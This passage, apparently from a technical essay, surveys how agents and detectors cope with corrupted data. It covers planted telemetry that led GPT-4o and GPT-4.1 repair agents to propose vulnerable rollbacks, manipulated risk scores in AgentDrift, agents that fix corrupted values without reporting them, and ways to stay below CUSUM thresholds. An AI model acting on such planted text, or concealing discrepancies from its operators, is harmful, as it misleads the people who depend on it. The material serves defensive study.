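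In a larger test, the proxy kept corrupting suitable results with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The test included 1,572 runs with the three two-attempt methods, and corrupted data reached the agent in 1,054 of them. In 101 runs, the agent went back to the data and still gave the wrong answer that the proxy had prepared. In 78 of these, every relevant check also returned corrupted data. Each of the other 23 included at least one unaltered result, but the scoring program could match only one of those to the right answer. So in most of the 101 runs, the agent looked for better evidence and did not get it, rather than getting it and ignoring it.

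Even when a check succeeds, the agent may not report the problem. The two people who marked answers by hand also examined 77 runs in which corrupted data had reached the agent. The agent made a fresh check in 64 and recovered the right answer in 60, but it explicitly mentioned a discrepancy in only one. The operator of such an agent would get correct answers and no sign that a tool had returned false data. If a clerk had falsified the data, nobody would investigate and he could do it again.

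### Required and optional checks

A checking tool is of no use if the model doesn't call it. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi measured this with 31 problems in algebra, calculus, number theory and arithmetic, which they gave to Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. A hidden program replaced at most one tool result per problem with a plausible wrong one. The agents worked under four arrangements:

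| Arrangement | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No checking step | 21 of 29 correct | 22 of 27 correct |
| Required second look before submitting | 28 of 28 | 27 of 27 |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 23 of 29 | 20 of 25 |
| Optional check by a different calculation | 23 of 29 | 22 of 26 |

The optional reviews were hardly better than no checking, mainly because the agents seldom asked for them. They requested the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 runs and the different calculation in 19 of 55. When they did, the final answer was correct in 25 of 26 runs. The reviews might do less well if the agents always used them, because an agent may ask for a review mainly when an error is easy to see.

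The required second look doesn't fully explain the agents' perfect score in that condition either. After the wrong result, the agents repeated the same tool call in 11 of the 55 runs and got the true value, just as in a retry. They made a different call in 39 runs. In the other five, they called no further tool and were still right, probably because the problems were easy enough to solve without one.

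Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi recommend guaranteed checks, whereas Tao and Yin found no clear benefit from an instruction to verify. The two results are compatible because most of the corruption in both tests occurred only once, so an agent that called its tools again had a good chance of getting the correct value. A required check makes the agent do this every time. Neither result shows that a model can recover by reasoning more about a corrupted value when its tools keep returning the same one.

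Required checks also cause false alarms. With clean data, each model rejected a correct tool result in one of 31 problems. Two cases in 62 are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could be below 1% or above 10%. At the observed 3%, an agent that checked the distributor's 10,000 series daily would question more than 300 correct values each time. The language models in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* reported problems in over a quarter of the trials where nothing was wrong, so the rate evidently depends a lot on the task and the prompt.

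### Financial advice from false risk scores

In the tests described so far, the agents could still get the true data. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could not. They took real conversations between an adviser and ten investors, each 23 turns long, and had language models recommend shares at every turn. They ran each conversation once with clean market data and once with manipulated data.

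The manipulation turned the risk scale upside down. A share with a score of r from 1 to 5 received a score of

6 − r,

so Tesla, one of the riskiest shares at 5, appeared as one of the safest at 1. The tools also returned price statistics and headlines that fitted the false scores, and they offered a highly leveraged fund as if it were safe. Wu and colleagues counted a turn as unsuitable if the agent recommended at least one product that was too risky for the investor's stated wishes.

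With manipulated data, the seven models made unsuitable recommendations in 65% to 93% of turns, and none of them questioned the data in any of the 1,563 turns. With clean data, they still made unsuitable recommendations in 46% to 78% of turns. There were only ten shares to choose from, and the investors' stated wishes did not always match their choices, so the manipulation explains only part of the high rates.

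The usual measure of recommendation quality did not show the damage. It scores how closely a list of shares agrees with an expert ranking, and the experts had ranked some risky shares about as highly as safe ones, so the models' scores stayed roughly the same or rose. When Wu and colleagues gave no credit for shares that were too risky for the investor, the scores under manipulation fell to between 51% and 74% of the scores with clean data.

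The models missed the full reversal, but a simple program detected it every time by comparing each displayed score with a trusted reference and allowing a difference of one point. The program could not detect a milder attack that moved each score by at most one point, and under that attack the agent still made unsuitable recommendations in 94% of turns.

*Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the study with eight models, tests several ways to make the agents check their data. Asking a model to verify its own recommendation failed because the model read the same manipulated data again. Asking it to compare the data with what it had learned in training detected the manipulation much better. One leading model flagged the manipulation in 99% to 100% of turns but still recommended the unsuitable shares, so the investor was no safer.

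The study also found patterns of activity inside a model that distinguished manipulated data from randomly shuffled data. Directly changing the model's internal activity recovered less than 6% of the lost safety. The model apparently had the information needed to detect the manipulation, but it did not use that information in its advice.

The comparison with training knowledge worked because Tesla's reputation as a risky share is old and widely known. The same method would help little with a share listed last month or a store's order, where the agent needs a current record from an independent source.

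### Five answers from one wrong figure

Another common check is to ask a model the same question several times and trust the answer if most attempts agree. This can catch random errors. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested this check by giving every attempt the same wrong figure. They took 60 questions about company filings, each with the passage that contained the answer, and raised or lowered the relevant figure by 18% or 27%. Mistral-7B, a small language model, then answered each question five times.

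With the original passages, the average agreement among the five answers was 0.55, and the majority answer was right for half the questions. With the altered passages, agreement was slightly higher at 0.59, but the majority answer was never right. An operator who used agreement to measure confidence would have trusted the false figures slightly more than the true ones. Similarly, five copies of the replenishment agent reading the same order feed would all report 1,500 units.

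Rajpurohit and colleagues also compared two checks on the final answer. One tests whether the figure in the answer appears in the passage the model read. It flagged 21 of the 60 wrong answers (35%). The other tests whether the figure appears in the unaltered passage, and it flagged 46 (77%).

The check against the altered passage flagged 21 answers, which contained numbers that were not in that passage. These were the model's own mistakes and not the corruption, since an answer that copied the false figure would match the altered passage and pass. The check against the original passage flagged the same 21 answers and another 25, most of which presumably copied the false figure. The remaining 14 answers must have used some other number that appeared in both versions of the passage.

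The 77% is an upper limit, because a working system would first have to obtain an unaltered passage. The model's poor score on clean passages also suggests that it or the scoring program often picked the wrong number. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model that reasons step by step before answering, did no better at recovering the true figures. On 40 questions, its majority answer was right 35% of the time with clean passages and 3% with altered ones. The two checks flagged 68% and 90% of its answers.

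A similar error occurred in Rajpurohit and colleagues' own research-assistant program without anyone planting it. When someone asked about NVIDIA's revenue, the program took its figures from a sample file about AMD, a rival chip maker. The answer passed a built-in check because every number in it matched the program's notes, which were also about AMD.

### Planted telemetry

A server-repair agent relies on telemetry (metrics, traces and logs). Some of this data contains text from outsiders, because programs often record what a user sent when a request fails. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security, 2026) that an outsider without a login can mislead the agent by planting text in this data. The planted text resembled a diagnosis of a fault and recommended a repair that would weaken the system's security, such as returning to an old software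 version with a known vulnerability.

In 180 trials, agents given telemetry with an attacker's text planted in it proposed the attacker's harmful repair 90% of the time. The trials covered two agent designs, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three sample systems: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. The rate was lowest on the hotel service, at 82%, because its telemetry distorted the planted text. The attack counted as successful when the agent proposed the repair, so in a system where an engineer approves repairs, it would also have to fool the engineer.

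The researchers then replaced the false diagnosis with ordinary prompt injections. None succeeded, even in the setting where the original attack had worked best, and the agents recognised more than half as malicious. Three commercial or research detectors for prompt injection failed to stop the false diagnoses reliably. The agents had apparently learned to distrust commands in their data, but not plausible explanations of a fault, which repair agents look for.

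Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Before the agent goes into service, a program sends harmless marker text to every public part of the system, then searches the telemetry for it to find which fields an outsider can fill. Once the agent is running, another program replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 50 errors.

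With this cleaning, none of the attacks succeeded, and the researchers report that the agents did their ordinary repair work almost as well as before. But the researchers only reran attacks they had already designed. An attacker who knew about the cleaning would look for a field that the markers had missed. The researchers think this is unlikely to succeed if the operators prepare thoroughly, because operators know their own system better than an outsider does.

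The cleaning works because a repair agent rarely needs the text that users type. The replenishment agent could apply the same cleaning to the comment field of an order, but not to the quantity. If a program replaced 1,500 with "Quantity#12", the agent would no longer have the number it needs to place the order.

### Stronger models

Stronger models than those tested are now in use, and they may not fail at the same rates. In several of the tests, the more capable model resisted better. Corruption lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score on the mathematics problems by about 19 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by about 28. The planted telemetry misled GPT-4.1 in 84% of trials and GPT-4o in 96%. Pasquini and colleagues think GPT-4.1 was better at noticing that the planted entries looked broken and contained out-of-place text.

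In the financial test, by contrast, the larger models did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unsuitable recommendations in 93% of manipulated turns and GPT-5.2 in 88%, compared with 65% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. *Sell Me This Stock* attributes this to models basing their reasoning closely on the data their tools return, which normally makes them more useful. Across all the models, 80% of the risk scores they cited were exact copies of the manipulated values. The comparison is rough because the models also differed in how risky their advice was with clean data.

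These findings are consistent with stronger models being better at using whatever evidence they have. A model could recalculate on the mathematics problems and notice a badly formed entry in the telemetry. But the manipulated market data was consistent and well formed, and the agent had no other source to consult. A stronger model might also have done better on the 24 questions about penguins, cars and bicycles by asking for the sum and the count and calculating the average itself. That check would also have failed if the proxy had changed the sum, the count and the rows to match.

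## What the agent does after an alarm

After an alarm, the replenishment agent still has to decide what to buy this week without knowing whether the stores ordered 1,500 units or 1,000. It can fetch the data again, keep using the last good value, substitute an estimate, buy a limited amount, ask a planner or stop buying. The later options generally cost more, and any of them can do harm if the flagged value was correct.

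### When holding an order pays

Suppose that buying on a false figure would leave the distributor with 500 surplus units at a cost of $5,000, and that delaying a correct order until a planner has checked it would cost $200 in lost sales. Let p be the probability that the flagged value is corrupted. The agent should hold the order if

p × (cost of acting on a corrupted value) > (1 − p) × (cost of delaying a correct one).

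If 3% of alarms are true, as with the three-sigma threshold earlier, the two sides are

0.03 × $5,000 = $150 and 0.97 × $200 = $194.

Holding costs more on average, so the agent should buy despite the alarm. The average costs of holding and buying are equal at p = 200 / 5,200, or about 3.8%.

A cheap second reading can be better than either choice. Suppose a query to the stores' own systems exposes 90% of corrupted values and wrongly contradicts 2% of correct ones. If the agent holds the order only when the two readings disagree, the expected loss is

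0.03 × 0.1 × $5,000 + 0.97 × 0.02 × $200 ≈ $19.

This is $131 less than the loss from buying without a second reading, so the query is worth making if it costs less than $131.

The agent should estimate p for each alarm instead of using one average. A failed balance check raises p, and a promotion in the calendar lowers it. At p = 0.5, the comparison is $2,500 against $100, so the agent should clearly hold. The cost of delay also varies, and may double if a planner takes two days instead of one. Past alarms are a poor guide to p when someone is attacking the system, because an attacker can choose the product and week in which a false order does the most damage.

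### Another reading, an old value or an estimate

Fetching the value again helps only against temporary errors, as Tao and Yin's tests showed. The agent also needs a limit on retries. If a temperature has really risen to 3.5 standard deviations above normal, and each reading has a random error of one standard deviation, a single reading has a 31% chance of falling below a threshold of three standard deviations. An agent that keeps reading until one value passes would accept the temperature as normal within five tries 84% of the time.

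Reusing the last good value works for quantities that change slowly. In March, last week's orders of 1,000 units are a reasonable substitute for this week's, but they probably wouldn't be in the week before Christmas.

The lending protocol Venus lost money in May 2022 because it kept using an old price. As the cryptocurrency LUNA collapsed, LUNA's price feed reached a preset floor and its operator, Chainlink, suspended it at $0.107, according to Venus Protocol. Venus kept lending at that price while LUNA fell further. Two accounts deposited 230 million LUNA and borrowed about $13.5 million, according to a Venus statement quoted in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*. The deposit was worth over $24 million at the suspended price but $2.3 million at the market price of about $0.01, roughly $11 million less than the loans.

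A held value therefore needs an expiry time, and the agent should limit what it does with that value. For example, a lending contract could accept repayments but refuse new loans while the price is out of date.

The agent can also calculate a substitute from other data. If the stock feed fails, the agent can take the last count, add deliveries and subtract sales. Errors in this estimate accumulate. If each week adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 60 units, the error after t weeks has a standard deviation of 60√t, which is 120 units after four weeks and 180 after nine. Unrecorded theft would make the error grow faster. The agent should label its estimates and keep them out of the baseline, or it will check new data against its own estimates.

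### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending data with false spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), concludes that the unit had probably labelled values of one quantity as another. The flight computers received some of the false values as angle-of-attack readings.

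The computers compared the three angle-of-attack readings 25 times a second. They used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds if either moved too far from the median of all three. If a reading stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. These rules handled single spikes and permanent failures. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next average without comparing it with sensor 3 or limiting how far it could jump.

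Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with two spikes from sensor 1:

| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | normal | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | spike lasting less than a second | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | jumps to 26° |
| After 1.6 seconds | normal | 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |

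An angle of 26 degrees was above the limit at which the computers act to prevent a stall, so they pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his control stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The computers normally limited how fast the angle they used could change, to smooth out sudden errors. They did not apply this limit to the first value after the hold, but they applied it to later values, so the false angle took longer to disappear. As a result, a spike that lasted 0.4 seconds past the end of the hold produced a dive command that lasted about 1.8 seconds. Less than three minutes later, more spikes caused a second, weaker dive.

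The median of the three sensors' readings would have stayed near 2.3 degrees throughout. Airbus had avoided using the median because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong even if sensor 1 was correct.

The computers filtered out almost all the spikes on flight 72, and in 2006 the same unit had produced spikes for half an hour without any reported effect on the flight path. The accident was the only one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours. The ATSB recommends that designers test how a system responds to different inputs in each mode, especially when it changes between modes. The replenishment agent would have the same weakness if it ignored one false order, bought last week's quantity and then accepted the next order unchecked.

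### Limits on the action

The flight computers acted on a false reading, but they had limited control over the elevators, the control surfaces that raise and lower the nose. One protection could move them by 4 degrees and another by a further 6, and the first dive used all 10. Near the ground, one protection had a two-second delay and the other was unavailable. The aircraft lost 690 feet, and the investigators considered it very unlikely that the fault could have destroyed it.

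These limits did not prevent injuries. The dive threw people who weren't strapped in against the ceiling, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt. Of the occupants known to be wearing seat belts, 7% needed hospital treatment, compared with 32% of those known to be sitting without one.

A maximum order protects the distributor in the same way. Suppose the purchasing system never accepts more than 2,000 units of the product a week. If the clerk changes the order to a million units and no detector raises an alarm, the agent can still buy only 1,000 units more than the stores need. At $10 per surplus unit, the distributor can lose at most $10,000 that week. The limit works without detection because the system compares the purchase with a fixed number, whether or not the order is true.

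The limit must not be calculated from the data it guards against. If the maximum were twice the recent average in the order feed, the clerk could raise it by inflating earlier orders. The distributor also needs a limit on total purchases over a month or a quarter, because false orders just under the weekly maximum add up. A maximum doesn't protect against orders that are too low, so the distributor needs a minimum too.

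The agent can also apply a tighter cap after an alarm, for example by buying 1,200 units now and leaving the other 300 for a planner to approve. If both costs are proportional to the number of units, this costs

0.03 × $2,000 + 0.97 × $120 ≈ $176

on average, which is more than buying everything ($150) but less than holding all 500 extra units ($194). The cap makes more sense if p is uncertain or large errors are disproportionately expensive, for instance because the surplus would not fit in the warehouse.

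An agent that repairs servers needs a different kind of limit, such as a closed list of permitted repairs. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built one for a language model that responds to security alerts. The model chooses from six types of action, such as blocking a network address or stopping a program, and supplies the target, but it can't write commands. Ordinary software checks the target's format, inserts it into a prepared command and limits how many actions can run in one cycle. It also enforces a delay before the same rule can act on the same target again.

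The researchers tested the system with 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions. In 36 cases it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address. In one case it chose the right action but the wrong target, and the format check would have rejected the command. In the other four, it proposed blocking an address when it should have disabled a user account. All 41 actions required a person's approval, and none ran during the test.

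Those four proposals would presumably have passed the format check, since a wrong action can have a valid target. Someone who can forge log entries might likewise get the model to block a customer's address. The list of permitted actions also includes deleting files, so the operator has to consider how much damage each action could do. Telemetry planted by Pasquini and colleagues led agents to propose returning to a vulnerable software version. A list restricted to approved versions would have stopped this, but one that allowed a return to any earlier version would not have.

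### Asking a person

A planner can phone a store, which the agent may not be able to do, but planners have limited time. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the distributor's 28 or so daily alarms takes about seven hours. If a change in demand sets off alarms for 1,000 products at once, reviewing them takes 250 hours, or about 36 seven-hour days for one planner.

Some of Waymo's robotaxis were left waiting for human confirmation when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. In the system described by Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), human "fleet response" agents answer these requests. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals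 on the Saturday of the outage, but so many requests came in together that a backlog formed. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It now plans to give the cars information about regional outages so they can make more decisions on their own. A distributor could similarly group alarms that share a cause and ask a planner one question about all 1,000 products. Waymo did not publish waiting times or say how often its staff overruled a car, so its account is evidence of delay but does not show how well people judge cases under pressure.

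The crew of flight 72 had to judge warnings under much greater pressure. Stall and overspeed alarms sounded repeatedly although the aircraft was neither stalling nor flying too fast, and fault messages replaced one another too quickly for the crew to work through them. The investigators found that the crew had shown sound judgement, but the crew could not identify the cause, and the actions recommended on the screen did not prevent the second dive. The investigators thought the lack of a timely message that the unit's air data had failed mattered more than the number of messages. For the replenishment agent, an alert showing the order, the till sales, the stock plan and the login that last changed the order would be more useful than "unusual quantity".

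Security analysts face a similar load every day. Koutidis and colleagues cite field studies in which most of the alerts analysts handle are false positives. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) cites an industry survey in which organisations spent nearly 21,000 hours a year on false alarms, roughly the working time of ten people. These figures measure the time analysts lose, not the share of real attacks they miss when tired.

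### Stopping

An agent that stops can't act on more false data, but its work still has to get done. On 28 August 2023, a computer that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control received one it classified as not credible. The Independent reports that the computer shut down to avoid passing corrupted data to controllers. The backup system then received the same plan and shut down too, leaving staff to process flight plans by hand. The repair took longer because the engineer responsible for the system was on call but not on site.

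The flight plan may have been correct. Computer Weekly calls it incorrectly formatted, but the investigators quoted by The Independent found that the sender had filed it according to standard procedures. The main system acted as programmed, according to Computer Weekly's article on the official inquiry, the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). If the software could have set aside one plan and continued with the rest, a person could have dealt with just that plan. The replenishment agent should likewise stop buying one product, or stop using one feed, before it stops buying altogether.

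Stopping also requires a safe state to stop in. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. But a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

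### Attacks that exploit the response

The borrowers on Venus exploited a frozen price without having to cause the freeze. An attacker who knows how an agent responds to alarms can also trigger that response. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) points out that attackers can enlarge the difference between predicted and actual values to produce false alarms, or shrink it to avoid detection.

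An attacker may provoke alarms to use up the reviewers' time. Huang and Zhu describe an attacker who repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins produce so many alerts that the operators overlook the temperature alarm. In their simulations, a program that learned which alerts to make less noticeable reduced the risk from such attacks by up to 20%. They modelled the operators' attention mathematically and did not test the program on people.

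At the distributor, the clerk could make small false changes to hundreds of cheap products and hide one expensive order among them. The damage then depends on how the agent handles alarms that nobody has reviewed in time. If it buys the full quantity after a day, the false order goes through, but if it waits indefinitely, the clerk can stop the distributor from buying hundreds of products. Buying the usual quantity and holding only the excess limits both kinds of damage. Planners should also review alarms in order of expected loss rather than arrival, so that hundreds of cheap products don't delay the review of the expensive one.

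An attacker can also try to get a correct source excluded. The A321 near Pamplona rejected its one working sensor because two frozen ones agreed, and someone who controlled two of an agent's three sources could cause the same result deliberately. Permanent exclusion makes this easier. Suppose the clerk controls only the order feed, but can delay updates from the stores' systems for an hour. If the agent permanently drops a source after one disagreement, it will have only the order feed and the delivery bookings left after that hour, and it cannot tell which is wrong when they differ. An agent that excludes a source should therefore keep recording its values, alert a person and readmit the source once someone has found the cause.

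## Attacks that stay below the threshold or move the baseline

An attacker who knows how a detector works can choose values that it won't flag. Suppose the clerk with a login to the ordering system has learned the replenishment agent's settings, and every week enters the largest false order they allow. Control engineers call this a stealthy attack because the detector in use raises no more alarms than usual during it. The operator can't expect to catch the attack with that detector, but can choose settings that limit how much the clerk gains.

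### The most that CUSUM lets through

Suppose the agent runs CUSUM with a fixed baseline of 1,000 units. Each week the running sum S rises by at least z − k, where z is the reported order's distance above the baseline in standard deviations. If S starts at zero, then after n weeks

S(n) ≥ z(1) + z(2) + … + z(n) − nk.

The agent raises no alarm as long as S(n) ≤ h, so an attacker who avoids alarms must keep

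z(1) + z(2) + … + z(n) ≤ h + nk.

With h = 5 and k = 0.5, the limit for ten weeks is 5 + 10 × 0.5 = 10 standard deviations, or 1,000 units.

The clerk can reach this limit exactly because he sets the reported order himself, so random variation in the real orders can't push the sum past the alarm threshold. He could enter 1,550 units in the first week, which brings S to 5, and 1,050 every week after that. If the agent also applies a threshold of three standard deviations, he can enter 1,300 twice and then 1,050 eight times, which gives the same total over the ten weeks.

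A careless clerk who added 100 units to each real order also gained about 1,000 units in ten weeks, but then set off an alarm. The careful clerk sets off no alarm and can keep adding 50 units a week, which brings his total for the year to 3,100. If the three-sigma threshold were the only check, he could add 300 units every week, or 15,600 in a year.

Lowering k to 0.25 reduces what the clerk can add in the long run to 25 units a week, but h has to rise to about 8.4 to keep false alarms 931 weeks apart. His gain over ten weeks then rises slightly, to about 1,090 units, while his gain over a year falls to about 2,140. The better setting depends on how soon something else, such as a stock count in the distributor's own warehouse, would reveal the surplus.

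The same bound applies to CUSUM on the balance check, where the usual error is 60 units instead of 100. If the clerk can't alter the till data or the stock plan, he can add only 600 units in ten weeks.

### Attacks that keep the usual number of false alarms

*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) divides stealthy attacks into two classes. A zero-alarm attack always keeps the detector's score at or below the threshold. A hidden attack raises alarms as often as false alarms occur in normal operation.

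An absence of false alarms can reveal tampering when readings are frequent. Detectors like those in Blakely's tests normally raise about three false alarms a day, so a week without one would be strong evidence that someone was controlling the readings. The weekly order series has a false alarm only about once in 18 years, so nobody would notice that the alarms had stopped.

A hidden attack avoids this giveaway. It can also do more damage, because the few readings that will raise an alarm anyway can be as large as the attacker likes. In practice, the attacker would probably keep even those moderate, because a very large reading may make an operator look more closely.

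### Damage as the measure of a detector

The usual scores for detectors don't measure how well they perform against an attacker who adapts. Researchers typically calculate recall, for example, by running the same recorded attacks against several thresholds. But an attacker who knows that the operator has lowered the threshold will shrink the attack to stay below it, so recall stays at zero for every threshold.

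Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, therefore measure how much damage an undetected attack can do. They plot two quantities for each detector:

- on the vertical axis, the largest deviation per unit of time that an attacker can cause without an alarm;
- on the horizontal axis, the mean time between false alarms.

Each threshold gives one point on a curve. When two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the one with the lower curve is better. The horizontal axis shows the time between false alarms rather than their rate, because a rate of 0.1% means little without knowing how often the detector makes a decision.

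The replenishment agent's two history checks can serve as an example. The table assumes normally distributed forecast errors, looks only for increases and averages the damage over ten weeks:

| Mean time between false alarms | Undetected units a week, simple threshold | Undetected units a week, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 335 weeks | 275 | 90 |
| 931 weeks | 307 | 100 |
| 2,553 weeks | 336 | 110 |

CUSUM allows about a third of the damage at every false alarm level. Over a single week, however, it allows more, because with h = 5 it would let through a jump of 550 units.

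Urbina and colleagues first show how ordinary tests can mislead. They worked on a room-sized water treatment plant, where a controller adds acid whenever the water's pH is too high. In their first attacks, they reported a false high pH or kept the acid pump running against the controller's orders. CUSUM, combined with a simple model of the plant, caught all of these attacks and was perfect by the usual scores. A simple threshold missed the attack on the pump.

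They then built attacks that adapted to the detector. A pH below 5 damages the plant's filters and pipes. To reach that level undetected, the attacker needed less than three minutes with a linear model of the plant and more than five with the most detailed nonlinear model. No model could prevent the damage if the attacker had enough time. These comparisons covered only detectors that raised a false alarm every two minutes or so, a rate no plant operator would accept.

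In the second experiment, the attackers falsified the level readings from a tank so that the water appeared to rise more slowly than it did. The controller closes the inlet at a reported level of 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so to cause a spill the reported level had to be 0.3 metres too low by the time the inlet closed. Undetected attacks lasting 40 minutes on average could do this against a simple threshold, unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. CUSUM could prevent a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes, or about eight a day. That rate is a rough estimate because the recording of normal operation lasted only eight hours, long enough for about three such alarms.

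The simple threshold did so badly because the model predicts each water level from the last reported one. If the attacker shifts a reading by the full threshold, the next prediction starts from the false value, and the attacker can shift the next reading by the same amount. Under CUSUM, the attacker can use up the threshold only once, and after that can add only the allowance k to the error at each step.

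CUSUM also did better on recordings from a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers. In the same recordings, a model that predicted one signal from another, closely related one limited the attacker further, as long as he had compromised only one of the two. The chosen pair had a correlation of 0.9996, so most pairs would probably help less.

In a simulated power grid, the researchers altered both sensor readings and commands to the equipment. A controller that adds up past errors eventually corrected the false commands, but it did not protect against false readings. False readings are also safer for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because the attacker knows exactly what the detector will receive, whereas the effect of a false command depends on how much electricity customers use.

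Urbina and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold. A real clerk may know less and would have to stay further below the threshold, so the measure overstates what most attackers could do. Using the measure also requires finding the worst undetected attack, which is easy for CUSUM on one series but can be hard for a neural network with many inputs. This may be why researchers still mostly report detection rates for fixed attacks, as Blakely did in 2026.

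*Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) estimates the shortest time an attacker would need to cause damage undetected. The method calculates every state to which a stealthy attack could drive the system and warns the operator if any is unsafe. In simulations, it warned of slow attacks before they could do harm.

The distributor could make a similar estimate. If its warehouse has room for 1,500 surplus units, or 15 standard deviations, a clerk facing CUSUM with h = 5 and k = 0.5 needs 20 weeks to fill it, since 5 + 20 × 0.5 = 15. A quarterly stock count would happen before then. With the simple threshold alone, the clerk needs only five weeks, so a quarterly count might come too late.

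### How slow any detector must be

The bound of h + nk applies to CUSUM, and another test might detect an attack that CUSUM misses. For instance, if the clerk enters exactly 1,050 every week, a test that measures variation would flag the orders as too steady. He can avoid this by adding the usual random variation to his false orders. The more closely his data resemble normal data, the longer any detector must take to detect the attack.

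The standard measure of this resemblance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is the probability density of the attacked data and q that of normal data, it is

D(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ) dx.

The logarithm measures how strongly a reading x favours "attack" over "normal". The divergence is the average of this evidence per reading during an attack. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case no test can tell them apart. If both are normal distributions with standard deviation σ, and the attack shifts the mean by b, the formula becomes

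D = b² / (2σ²).

A detector has to wait until the evidence is too strong to be a likely product of chance. If false alarms are to come only once in T readings, it needs evidence of about ln T. Each independent reading contributes D on average, so the delay is roughly

ln T / D.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that for very large T, no detector can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than this. For T = 931 weeks the formula is too rough, so the next table instead uses the fastest test, CUSUM with k set to half the shift:

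| Units added each week | Divergence D | Average delay | Units added by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 10 weeks | about 1,000 |
| 50 | 0.125 | 30 weeks | about 1,500 |
| 25 | 0.031 | 81 weeks | about 2,000 |

Halving the weekly amount cuts the divergence to a quarter, so the delay before an alarm grows faster than the weekly gain shrinks. A patient clerk therefore gets more in total before the alarm, although he needs a year and a half to get 2,000 units.

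The operator can raise the divergence by predicting orders more accurately, but not by switching to another test on the same data. If the agent compares orders with till sales, σ falls from 100 to 60 units. An extra 100 units a week then gives a divergence of 1.39 instead of 0.5, so each week provides almost three times as much evidence.

Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, use this measure to design a detector. They study attackers who add a constant error, or bias, to some of a system's sensors. The detector predicts each reading, takes the residual and corrects its next prediction by some fraction of it. This fraction is called the gain. When several sensors are involved, the divergence is

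D = ½ r̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r̄,

where r̄ lists the shifts that the attack causes in the residuals, and Σ describes how the residuals normally vary together. For one sensor, this is the same as b² / (2σ²) with b as the shift in the residual.

One approach is to treat the design as a contest between attacker and designer. For any gain, the attacker picks the bias that does a required amount of damage with the smallest divergence. The designer picks the gain that maximizes this smallest divergence.

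The best gain depends on when the operator wants to detect the attack, because the detector adapts to the false readings. Suppose the agent corrects its forecast by a quarter of each residual, and the clerk starts adding 100 units a week. The average residual shifts by 100 units in the first week, then by 75, 56 and 42 in the next three weeks as the forecast catches up. If the usual size of the residuals stays at 100 units, the divergence falls from 0.5 to 0.28, 0.16 and 0.09. The false orders in the fourth week provide less than a fifth as much evidence as those in the first, though they are just as harmful.

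Dong and Teixeira prove that the Kalman filter, a standard method that minimizes prediction errors, is the best choice for detecting the first false reading, whichever sensors the attacker controls. One step later, or after the system has settled, a different filter gain may be better. An operator who cares about both early and late detection has to compromise.

An attacker can also introduce the bias gradually. If the first step is a tenth of the final bias, the divergence of the first reading is a hundredth of what it would be if the full bias were applied at once, which makes early detection nearly hopeless. The best gains for the first reading and for the settled system stay the same, though, so the designer has to recalculate only the gain for the step in between.

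The method assumes a linear system with a known model and normally distributed noise, which fits a heating system better than a shop's orders. It also measures the evidence at a single moment rather than the total over many readings, so it doesn't give an estimate of how long a detector like CUSUM would take to detect an attack.

### Raising the four-week average

When a forecast adapts to false readings, an attacker like the clerk can raise the limit itself instead of staying just below a fixed one. Under Flowr's 40% rule, with its four-week average, the limit can rise quickly.

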